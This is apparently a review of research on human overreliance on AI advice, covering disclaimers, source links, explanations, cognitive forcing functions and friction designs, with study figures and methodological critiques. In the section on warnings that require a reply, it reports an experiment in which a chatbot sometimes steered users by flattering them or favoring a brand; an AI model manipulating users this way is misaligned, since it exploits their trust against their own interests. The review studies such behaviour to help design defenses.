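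*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That reading is harsher than the account by Bo and colleagues, who found that behavior changed on one task. Still, the disclaimer worked on logic questions but not on estimating the number of beans in a jar, which is weak support for requiring a disclaimer on every AI output.

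A disclaimer might also make a system seem more trustworthy. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. These ratings are hard to take seriously, because the average was 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, against 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. Some participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits. Disclaimers could plausibly backfire in this way, but Todkar did not measure whether anyone accepted more errors.

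### Sources and inconsistencies in chatbot answers

Source links should reduce the effort of checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users can quickly compare a fact with outside sources, whereas people using many decision aids have practically no way to verify a recommendation in time. On the cost-benefit account, overreliance should therefore be easier to prevent with chatbots. However, people may treat the link itself as proof and never open it.

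Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a fictional chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details like those chatbots usually provide), three links, both or neither.

| The answer came with | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Rating of the justification for wrong answers (out of 7) |
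|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 78.2% | 32.8% | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 5.51 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 5.44 |

Explanations again made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so the pattern Bansal and colleagues found in 2020 also holds for fluent explanations by a modern language model. Sources reduced both kinds of error, which no other measure had done reliably. But as in the meal experiment, people gave higher ratings to the design that was worse for catching errors.

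The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the chatbot's answer was wrong, so people who opened them could often find the right answer. Real products sometimes link to pages that do not support their claims, and such links would be unlikely to help.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people clicked for only about a quarter of the answers that had sources. When the chatbot was wrong, 37% of those who clicked gave the right answer, compared with 24% of those who did not. Opening a source therefore seems to have helped, although people who click may be more careful to begin with, and 63% of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer.

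People accepted about 76% of the chatbot's wrong answers when it gave sources they didn't open, compared with about 81% when it gave no sources. This is some evidence against the worry that the mere presence of links leads people to accept more errors. The evidence is weak because some of the people who ignored the links may have already doubted the answer.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the replies. They trusted replies with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. They trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 replies and trusted those replies less, perhaps because they checked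 when they were already suspicious.

These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that when a chatbot was wrong, people were more confident in their final answers if it gave sources, even though they accepted fewer of its errors. Ding and colleagues measured only trust, so their experiment cannot show whether random citations cause people to accept more wrong answers.

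Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions to questions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. The result still fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can find the contradiction without outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them.

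Work from 2026 mostly covers how people check AI output and how designers can make checking easier. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes people who trusted a chatbot highly and checked its answers by asking it again. People with less trust looked elsewhere but were satisfied with a single source that agreed. Such checks have a low *d* because they take some effort and reveal few errors. *VArify* (2026) points out that citations can require a lot of reading, and cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong output too much when it came with helpful-looking diagrams.

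*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tests the most promising design, citations that show the analytic steps and results behind a chatbot's claims about data. People rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated wrong claims as less accurate with the citations than with program code or no explanation. The researchers suspect that the steps were easier to follow than code, much as a highlighted path was easier to check than written directions. Ratings improved for both kinds of claim, though these results don't show whether people's decisions would improve too.

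### Which measures to use

Of the recommended measures, accurate sources have the best evidence for reducing acceptance of wrong answers. Explanations also reduce it when checking them is much easier than doing the task and the error is visible in the explanation. Expressions of doubt can help too, but if the system is fairly accurate, they need to appear mainly on wrong answers. The evidence for general disclaimers is too limited to rely on.

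The measure that reduces overreliance most is not always the best choice. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation. If the rates in the table stayed the same and the chatbot were right 80% of the time, final accuracy would be about 65% with sources alone and 69% with sources and an explanation. Sources alone would give higher accuracy only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. Accepting every answer would give a higher accuracy than either, 80%, because people in the experiment also rejected many right answers to questions they knew little about. A designer might still prefer sources alone where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

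The lease tool would therefore do better to show the text of the relevant clause, and of any amendment to it, beside the notice period. A numbered link to a 40-page document would satisfy a guideline to provide sources, but it would leave the tenant with most of the work of checking. An explanation of how notice periods generally work would probably make the summary more convincing without helping the tenant check it.

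People in that experiment caught the most errors when they were given sources alone, but they still accepted 68% of the chatbot's wrong answers. The questions were unusually hard, so this is not an estimate for ordinary use. But all of these measures let users skip the check, and most of the people who had links to good sources did not open one.

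## Does making people think first reduce overreliance in AI-assisted decisions?

A forcing function makes checking harder to skip, usually by holding back the AI's answer until the user has had time or a reason to think about the problem. In the best-known experiment, forcing functions cut the share of wrong suggestions people accepted from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, and later studies have had mixed results.

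### Where forcing functions come from

Cognitive forcing functions began as a remedy for medical errors. A doctor who knows a disease well can still miss it, for instance by settling on the first diagnosis that fits most of the symptoms. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O’Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes cognitive bias as an important source of diagnostic error that is difficult to understand and teach.

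In medicine, a forcing function interrupts doctors while they are making a decision, for example with a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a pause before they commit to a diagnosis) or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Teaching doctors how their thinking can go wrong relies on them remembering the lesson in the clinic. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied forcing functions to AI-assisted decisions. It cites medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching did. In an AI product, an introductory screen about the system's limits is closer to teaching, while a question that appears beside a particular answer is closer to a time-out.

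Forcing functions are based on the theory that people think in two ways, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and automatic, and people use it for most decisions. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and takes effort. System 1 is usually good enough, and experts depend on it to recognize familiar patterns, but it leads to predictable mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that designers wrongly expect people to think slowly about each AI explanation. In their view, people avoid that effort by forming a general impression of how competent the AI is and following its suggestions on that basis. A forcing function should break this habit and get the user to judge each suggestion individually.

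In the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people decide whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. Forcing functions could work on this account too, because they reduce the extra effort that checking takes. Someone who has already worked out an answer can easily compare it with the AI's, and someone who has to wait anyway loses no time by thinking. The two accounts differ most clearly on tasks that people find too hard. If overreliance comes from a habit of fast thinking, interrupting that habit should help even on these tasks, but if it comes from the effort of checking, an interruption will do little for someone who cannot work out an answer.

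### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca, who also led the 2020 experiment on the fat content of meals, used meals again. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. Each choice had about ten options, so someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time.

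A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove from each meal and what to use instead. It chose the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested removing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which had few. Given a plate of chicken, broccoli and rice, for example, it might have missed the rice and suggested replacing the broccoli. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, so an attentive participant could notice that the rice was missing.

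There were six versions of the interface:

- **No AI:** participants saw only the photo and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the suggestion appeared immediately, with four possible replacements and figures for how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.
- **Uncertainty:** this was the same, but when the AI was unsure it also gave its confidence as a percentage.
- **Answer first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
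- **Wait:** a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.

The last three are the forcing functions, and each had some support from earlier research. People had made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves, and a deliberately slow algorithm had also improved results. The button was a response to evidence that people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts what they already think.

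Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analyzed results from 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly tried to remove ingredients that were not on the plate. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two interfaces, and the AI was wrong on three questions in each set.

The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove. They combine the two versions that showed the suggestion immediately into one group and the three forcing functions into another.

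| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function made the right choice more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion immediately. Both this difference and the fall in overreliance were statistically significant. But people with no AI did much better than either group on the same questions, so the forcing functions recovered only a little under half of the accuracy people lost by having the AI's help.

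The choice of a replacement is less informative because people couldn't work out the right answer from a photo. Buçinca and colleagues counted a replacement as right only if it had the best combined score for reducing carbohydrates and for flavor, and they calculated flavor similarity from the share of flavor molecules two ingredients have in common. People without AI got both choices right for 17% of meals. On this stricter measure, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

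### The effect on right advice

Buçinca and colleagues give no separate averages for the questions on which the AI was right, but these follow from the other figures. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so

accuracy on all questions = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI was right + 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong.

By this calculation, people who saw the suggestion immediately seem to have followed about 72% of the AI's right suggestions, and people with a forcing function about 67%. Nobody tested this difference for statistical significance, and it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would explain why catching more errors did not improve overall accuracy. The gain of 19 points applied to a quarter of the questions and the loss of five points to the other three quarters, so they nearly canceled out.

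People with a forcing function followed the AI less overall, but the drop was larger for its wrong suggestions (16 points) than for its right ones (five points). This is some evidence that they were judging the suggestions, not just rejecting more of them. Even so, they removed the right ingredient 57% of the time, while someone who accepted every suggestion would have done so 75% of the time.

The experiment can't show which of the three designs works best. The designs did not differ significantly, but not many people used each one. The paper's analysis of wrong suggestions covers 663 decisions, or 221 blocks of questions. If the blocks were spread evenly, each of the five AI interfaces had only about 44, which is too few to detect a moderate difference between two designs.

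It also can't show that people thought harder. In the on-demand version, a participant who never clicked the button could not copy the AI's mistakes or benefit from its correct suggestions. In the answer-first version, some people may have kept their first answer because they disliked changing their minds. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who had to wait formed a guess and then checked whether the AI's explanation supported it. This is plausible, but 30 seconds per question is a long wait. Over a block of 13 questions, including one for practice, it added six and a half minutes, in a study that took 15 minutes on average.

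The participants also had little financial incentive to be accurate. They earned $2.50 each, and a $3 bonus went only to the top performer in each of three groups. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy paid better, so a forcing function might make less difference where people already have a strong reason to check.

### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

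Buçinca and colleagues expected people to like a design less the more it reduced overreliance. They report in the abstract that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. This is one of the paper's best-known findings, but the average ratings only partly support it.

| Average rating (out of 5) | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
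|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People found the forcing functions significantly more complex than the versions that showed the suggestion immediately. They found the task about equally difficult, and their trust in the system and desire to use it did not differ significantly. They liked the forcing functions significantly more than having no AI.

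The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted the AI less, or liked the system less, tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues take this to mean that people did best in the conditions they liked least. But people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface. The three forcing functions also did not differ significantly in ratings or performance, so no one design was shown to be both the most effective and the least liked.

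On a more cautious reading, forcing functions made the system feel somewhat more complicated, and users may have liked it slightly less. A product team that saw slightly lower ratings and no improvement in accuracy would probably still drop the forcing function.

### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues wanted to know whether forcing functions mostly help people who already have an advantage. They used a four-item questionnaire to measure participants' need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard, and split them at the median. People high in need for cognition did have an advantage. With the AI's help, they removed the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the others.

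| | High: shown immediately | High: forcing functions | Low: shown immediately | Low: forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right choice when the AI was right (calculated) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions benefited people high in need for cognition more. Overreliance fell significantly in that group but not in the other, and only that group got significantly more meals completely right when the AI was wrong. The difference looks smaller in the table, where forcing functions raised the share of right choices when the AI was wrong by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other. Showing that one group benefited more requires testing the difference between those two gains,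 and the paper has no such test. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that the difference between the groups would not be significant for right choices, overreliance or fully correct answers.

The table also shows that when the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, people low in need for cognition accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people high in it, but they were no better at catching errors. They more often rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked a different wrong ingredient (38% of these questions, compared with 16% for the other group). Counting only how often people accepted wrong suggestions would have made the weaker group look more careful.

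Later research also supports this conclusion. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports a similar effect of need for cognition in experiments with a different kind of forcing function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites another study in which people high in need for cognition benefited more from an explanation without a recommendation, which meant they had to make the decision themselves.

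With forcing functions, people who enjoy thinking (those high in need for cognition) trusted the AI significantly less and wanted to use the system significantly less, while the ratings of people low in need for cognition did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter forcing functions might suit people low in need for cognition, who might benefit more from them and would still accept them. That would need testing, since this group also seems to have lost more right answers (seven points compared with four), based on the calculated figures.

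### Showing part of the answer

Another way to make people think is to show them only part of the AI's solution and leave the rest to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel, 2025) tested these partial explanations in two experiments with 264 and 210 participants. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), people who saw part of the solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution did better still.

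This counts against the idea that people catch more errors when an interface makes them do more of the work. A likely reason is that a complete solution contains more evidence. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could reject a wrong exit because the path to it went through a wall. If the interface had shown only the first half of the path, an error in the second half would have been much harder to find. A forcing function meant to help people catch errors can therefore hinder them if it hides the evidence. The three designs from 2021 avoid this problem because people who want the full explanation eventually get it.

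De Jong also reports that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This fits the cost-benefit account better than the idea that overreliance is a habit that only needs interrupting. It also suggests that forcing functions are weakest on problems users cannot solve alone, where they most need protection. Both summaries of the experiments mainly cover reliance on wrong answers, so it is unclear whether partial explanations also led people to reject more right ones.

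A related design phrases the AI's explanation as a question. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which people judged whether reasoning was sound. They were more accurate when the AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. Because accuracy improved overall, people must have gained more correct judgments than they lost.

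### Biased recommendations in psychiatry

The clearest failure was in a study of mental health emergencies by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026), which tested three forcing functions on decisions about whether a psychiatric patient was at risk of becoming violent. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three reduced how much the AI's recommendations biased the 373 participants. This was especially clear among people low in need for cognition, consistent with the 2021 results.

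The study was nearly twice the size of the nutrition experiment, so a lack of participants is unlikely to be the main reason for the different result. But the tasks differ in an important way. In the nutrition experiment, each wrong suggestion conflicted with something in the photo, so someone who thought about the meal had a fair chance of noticing. Violence risk is much harder to judge from the facts of a case. Bias is also a pattern across many cases. If an AI system more often rates patients from one ethnic group as dangerous, each recommendation may look defensible on its own, and thinking harder about a single patient won't reveal the pattern.

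*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 study of similar decisions, makes the failure more surprising. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice, but when a biased AI system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. If Vejandla and colleagues' participants were also unbiased on their own, answering first should have given them a sound judgment to fall back on.

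The 2022 study also included a simpler remedy, in which the AI system flagged a feature of the case instead of recommending an action. Both clinicians and non-experts then kept to their original, unbiased decisions, without any waiting or extra steps. However, people might also pay less attention to good advice when it comes as a flag.

The psychiatric result doesn't contradict the one from 2021, because the two kinds of study measure different things. It also doesn't establish whether forcing functions led people to reject sound recommendations, because the reported outcome is bias, not the number of such rejections. But it is a reason for caution about using forcing functions as a safeguard in medicine, where they originated. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that researchers had not yet explored how these strategies affect psychiatric decisions.

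### Warnings that require a reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that involved steering. They followed 53.7% when a cartoon dog warned them at the time, and 63.0% when the same warning also required a written reply.

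The version with the reply was not significantly different from either of the others. With only 30 people per group, the reply could have canceled half the benefit of the warning or made no difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. The results give designers no reason to think that a warning works better if people have to answer it.

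The forced reply also differed from the 2021 forcing functions because it came after the chatbot's recommendation, when people may already have been inclined to follow it. In the nutrition experiment, people had a chance to think before they saw the AI's answer. The chatbot experiment counted only decisions that followed steering, so it can't show whether the warnings also made people reject good recommendations.

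### What reviews conclude

No meta-analysis of forcing functions in AI-assisted decisions seems to exist yet. A table of common interventions in Raees and Papangelis's review lists cognitive forcing as having a positive influence on appropriate reliance, and displays of the AI's uncertainty and several kinds of explanation as having no effect. But the table cites only one study for cognitive forcing. The calculated figures from the nutrition experiment also suggest that "appropriate reliance" may be too generous a description, because overreliance fell while underreliance probably rose.

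Other reviewers are less positive. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people assign to language models, mentions work in which forcing functions worsened automation bias, and links this to alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. De Brito Duarte and Campos argue in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that forcing functions may reduce some biases and strengthen others. For example, a person who has to answer first could become attached to that answer and reject better advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compares interfaces for high-stakes decisions, warns that reflective questions can lead to overthinking or underreliance.

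These warnings are mostly about what could go wrong, and none includes figures on how often people rejected correct advice. This is the biggest gap in the research. Of the studies described here, only the nutrition experiment provides enough data to estimate that rate, and only from averages.

### Experts and repeated use

Most of this evidence comes from people doing an unfamiliar task once. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that their study used a single task with nothing at stake, but they expect the results to apply more widely because experts making critical decisions also take mental shortcuts. The doctors for whom forcing functions were first designed did take such shortcuts, but they were diagnosing patients without AI advice, and experts may respond to advice differently.

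Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites work led by the human factors researcher Susanne Gaube in which highly experienced people were too skeptical of AI output. If a forcing function makes such people rely on their own judgment even more, it could cause more errors than it prevents. De Jong adds that an expert may be able to evaluate the AI's advice immediately and find waiting for it tedious, while a novice might learn from working on the problem first.

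On the other hand, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests in the same article that professionals in fields like healthcare and law may be more willing to put up with friction than consumers, who tend to abandon products that demand mental effort. But a professional could tolerate a forcing function without making better decisions, so a trial with real experts would need to measure both tolerance and decision quality.

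Even less is known about how repeated use affects forcing functions. De Jong points out that researchers have mostly tested them within single sessions, and that people who repeatedly see the same prompt may learn to answer it without thinking. Research on computer security shows the same problem with repeated warnings, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that changing a warning's appearance can slow the decline in attention. A nurse who has to enter an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion might think carefully at first but type anything plausible after a few months.

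De Jong also worries that people may come to depend on the prompts. Someone who questions an AI's output only when the software asks them to may not develop the habit of doing it on their own. If their employer then switches to a tool without prompts, they could be worse off than a colleague who never had prompts. No study has followed people long enough to show whether this happens.

One way to limit habituation is to interrupt people less often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, based partly on the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. A system that did this well would annoy people less and lose fewer right answers, but it would need to predict which decisions would benefit.

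*Adjust for Trust* uses the user's trust as the trigger instead. In one of its experiments, people saw arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. This produced the highest accuracy and the least inappropriate reliance (overreliance and underreliance combined) on both tasks tested. The researchers also propose forcing users to pause only when their trust is high. Such a pause could catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, because it does not depend on the AI's confidence being low. Trust is hard to measure in a product, though, since few products could ask users to rate it after every problem, as these experiments did.

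## Does friction reduce overreliance in chatbots and writing tools?

Friction makes people ask chatbots and writing tools for less help, take longer and more often revise their first opinion of a draft, but it is much less clear that they accept fewer mistakes. In the one experiment that planted flaws in long AI-written drafts, no type of friction did significantly better in the main analysis than a plain "Proceed" button. Over several months, people who review code written by AI agents start to approve more of it and comment less, though nobody knows whether more errors get through.

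### Long output and many turns

In the experiments with meals and mazes, people judged one suggestion at a time, which was either right or wrong. A chatbot might instead write the tenant a two-page letter ending the tenancy, with 20 statements about dates, clauses and payments. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, about one letter in three contains at least one mistake. The tenant has little reason to reject the whole letter, because most of it is fine.

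This makes a forcing function harder to design. Answering a question about each of 20 statements could take the tenant longer than writing the letter, but with only one question about the whole letter, they wouldn't know where to look. If they had to give their own answer first, they would have to write the letter themselves.

Mistakes can also carry over from one turn to the next. Suppose the chatbot gets the notice period wrong in its first reply, and the tenant then asks for a letter and a calendar reminder. Both will repeat the mistake. If the tool asks the tenant to confirm the reminder, the tenant will probably compare it with the letter and find that they match. It might therefore help to direct people's attention to the chatbot's overall approach, where some of these mistakes begin.

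### Questioning the AI's plan

Many AI tools now list the steps they will take in a long task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan help people notice flaws in it. In their online experiment, 214 people in Britain and the United States completed five writing tasks. The first, a short library notice, was for practice. The others were an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a reorganization of council minutes, and a summary of a news article.

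For each task, participants clicked a button for AI help and saw a plan, followed by a finished draft. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which the researchers had prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the five plans had a planted flaw: an incorrect step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so it had the same flaw. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, went through their version of the friction, rated the work again and wrote feedback on any problems. There were four versions:

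- **No friction (60 people):** participants clicked "Proceed".
- **Assumptions (45 people):** participants picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. They could select from a list or write their own answer.
- **What-if (50 people):** participants chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both (59 people):** participants answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

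The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted a flawed draft in their feedback, and as underreliance when someone rejected a sound one. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The reported effect size implies a gap of no more than about 20 percentage points. No other difference in overreliance was significant, including that between the assumptions group and the group with no friction. The groups did not differ significantly in underreliance either.

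Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Their main results support a narrower claim, that the assumptions questions work better than the what-if questions, which might have made people less careful. The evidence for this narrower claim is also a little weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test seems to have treated each person's three judgments as if they came from three different people.

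A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the main results. Accuracy was 33% with the assumptions questions, 42% with both, 52% with no friction and 58% with the what-if questions, the reverse of the order in the main results. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. The most likely explanation is that the second analysis counted wrong judgments instead of right ones. It also shows people doing better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, while the main results show the opposite.

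If that explanation is correct, people who questioned assumptions were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 48% for people without friction, which would be a large improvement. However, the paper gives two p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, and the correction for multiple tests is too small to explain the difference between them. Until someone reanalyzes the data or repeats the experiment, the questions about assumptions seem promising but unproven.

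It is also unclear why these questions would work. GPT-4o wrote a list of possible assumptions for each step of the plan, whereas the what-if questions came from a template. The assumptions group therefore got extra information about where the plan might be weak, which could explain its advantage over the what-if group. If so, a designer could display the assumptions without asking anything.

None of the versions significantly increased overall workload, but people found the assumptions questions less mentally demanding than the two sets combined. Ghosh and colleagues also report that people considered the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. The version with both sets was rated most helpful but did not significantly reduce overreliance.

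In separate interviews, 12 people worked through some of the same tasks aloud. Five had concentrated on the draft, and three had used the plan only for reference. After being asked the questions, they went back to the plan, and often to the source material. One person had skimmed the analysis of product reviews without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that wasn't in the source. Similarly, if a lease tool listed the assumption that the contract had no amendments, the tenant would know to look for one. Listing assumptions is one of the few ways to draw attention to an omission.

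The experiment probably differs from ordinary use in two important ways. All participants had to write feedback on the AI's work and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so even the group without friction had a reason to look for problems. The planted flaws were also in the approach, and questions about the approach are unlikely to reveal an invented figure in a draft that follows a sensible plan.

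### Friction before the answer

Designers can also make people think before they see any output. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) added this step only on topics where a user seemed to know more than the model. They gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on four topics, with a button that revealed an AI model's answer. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model's average score in a short quiz on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers on that topic. A message next to the button compared their estimated score with the model's.

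| Topic | People who got friction (of 53) | AI's accuracy (approximate) | People's accuracy in the group without friction | People's accuracy in the friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 42 | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 49 | 30% | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 12 | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 0 | 90% | 67% | 67% |

The model was an early one from OpenAI, and the researchers deliberately lowered its accuracy on foreign policy and computer science.

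The friction group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often on all four topics, and people's accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in overreliance, but they counted clicks and did not count how often people accepted wrong answers. Several participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had. The prompt also told people that the AI did worse than they did, which may have discouraged them more than the extra click did. One participant called the prompt "a major factor" because of the figures in it.

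The biology result matters most for designers. Nobody got friction on biology questions, but people in the friction group still asked for the AI's answer less often. The AI was right about 90% of the time in biology and people about 67%, so they were mostly turning down good advice. Collins and colleagues suggest that warnings on other topics lowered people's opinion of the AI overall, or made them more confident in themselves. People in the friction group estimated that the AI would get 55% of biology questions right, compared with 60% in the other group, and both estimates were far too low.

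A lease tool could have the same problem. If it interrupted users whenever a contract had amendments, they might start to doubt its summaries of simple contracts too. A team that adds friction to risky answers should therefore also measure how often people reject the tool's safe ones.

Making people answer first did not protect them in a small experiment with a deliberately wrong chatbot. In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do gave 151 Vietnamese university students one reading-comprehension question. When students saw the chatbot's confident answer immediately, 35% chose the wrong option it recommended. When the chatbot sounded hesitant, 40% did, but the difference was not significant.

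Two other groups of students answered before they saw the chatbot's choice and could then change their answers. In one group, the share who chose the chatbot's wrong option rose from 40% to 64%. In the other, which also got advice on how to approach the text, the share rose from 23% to 53%. The students' confidence did not change significantly, so some may have switched without being convinced.

This experiment is too weak to show that forcing functions backfire. It used a single question, each group had only 30 to 49 students, and the chatbot was always wrong. Students who saw the chatbot's answer immediately were about as accurate as the other groups were before getting any advice on which option to choose, so many of them may have ignored the chatbot's answer. Asking a question twice can also suggest that the first answer was wrong. Still, many students changed their answer to match the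 chatbot's, so it would be unwise to assume that people will stick to their first answer.

### Friction at every turn

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) applied friction to every exchange with a chatbot. Their 24 participants each wrote eight pieces of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as technology and agriculture. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six experimental designs.

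| Design | What it did | Increase in feeling of ownership (5-point scale) | Better recall of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Required a prompt of at least 20 words; replies were at most about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Yes |
| User Echo | Made users draft their own response before the chatbot replied | 1.04 | No |
| Hold Reveal | Showed the reply only while users held down four keys | 1.00 | Yes |
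| Timer Lockout | Showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Yes |
| Less is More | Limited each reply to one sentence | 1.38 | Yes |
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 2.25 | Yes |

The last two columns compare each design with the ordinary chatbot. All six designs increased people's workload and writing time. A piece took a little over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. On average, every design was slower than writing without AI. Writing without AI also gave people the strongest feeling of ownership and the best recall, with an average recall score of 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot. For such short pieces, anyone who wants to stay involved in their writing would do better to write without AI.

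These results don't show whether friction reduces overreliance, because the topics required no factual knowledge and the study did not count the errors people accepted. People who remember their text well may find it easier to defend it or to notice a mistake later, but they can remember false statements just as well.

User Echo, the design most like answering first, was the only one that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had contributed an idea, they could simply adopt the finished text the chatbot built on it. But they also cite a study in which starting a task alone could improve people's critical thinking if they had enough time. Both findings are plausible, since a first draft gives people something to compare with the chatbot's version but doesn't make them do so.

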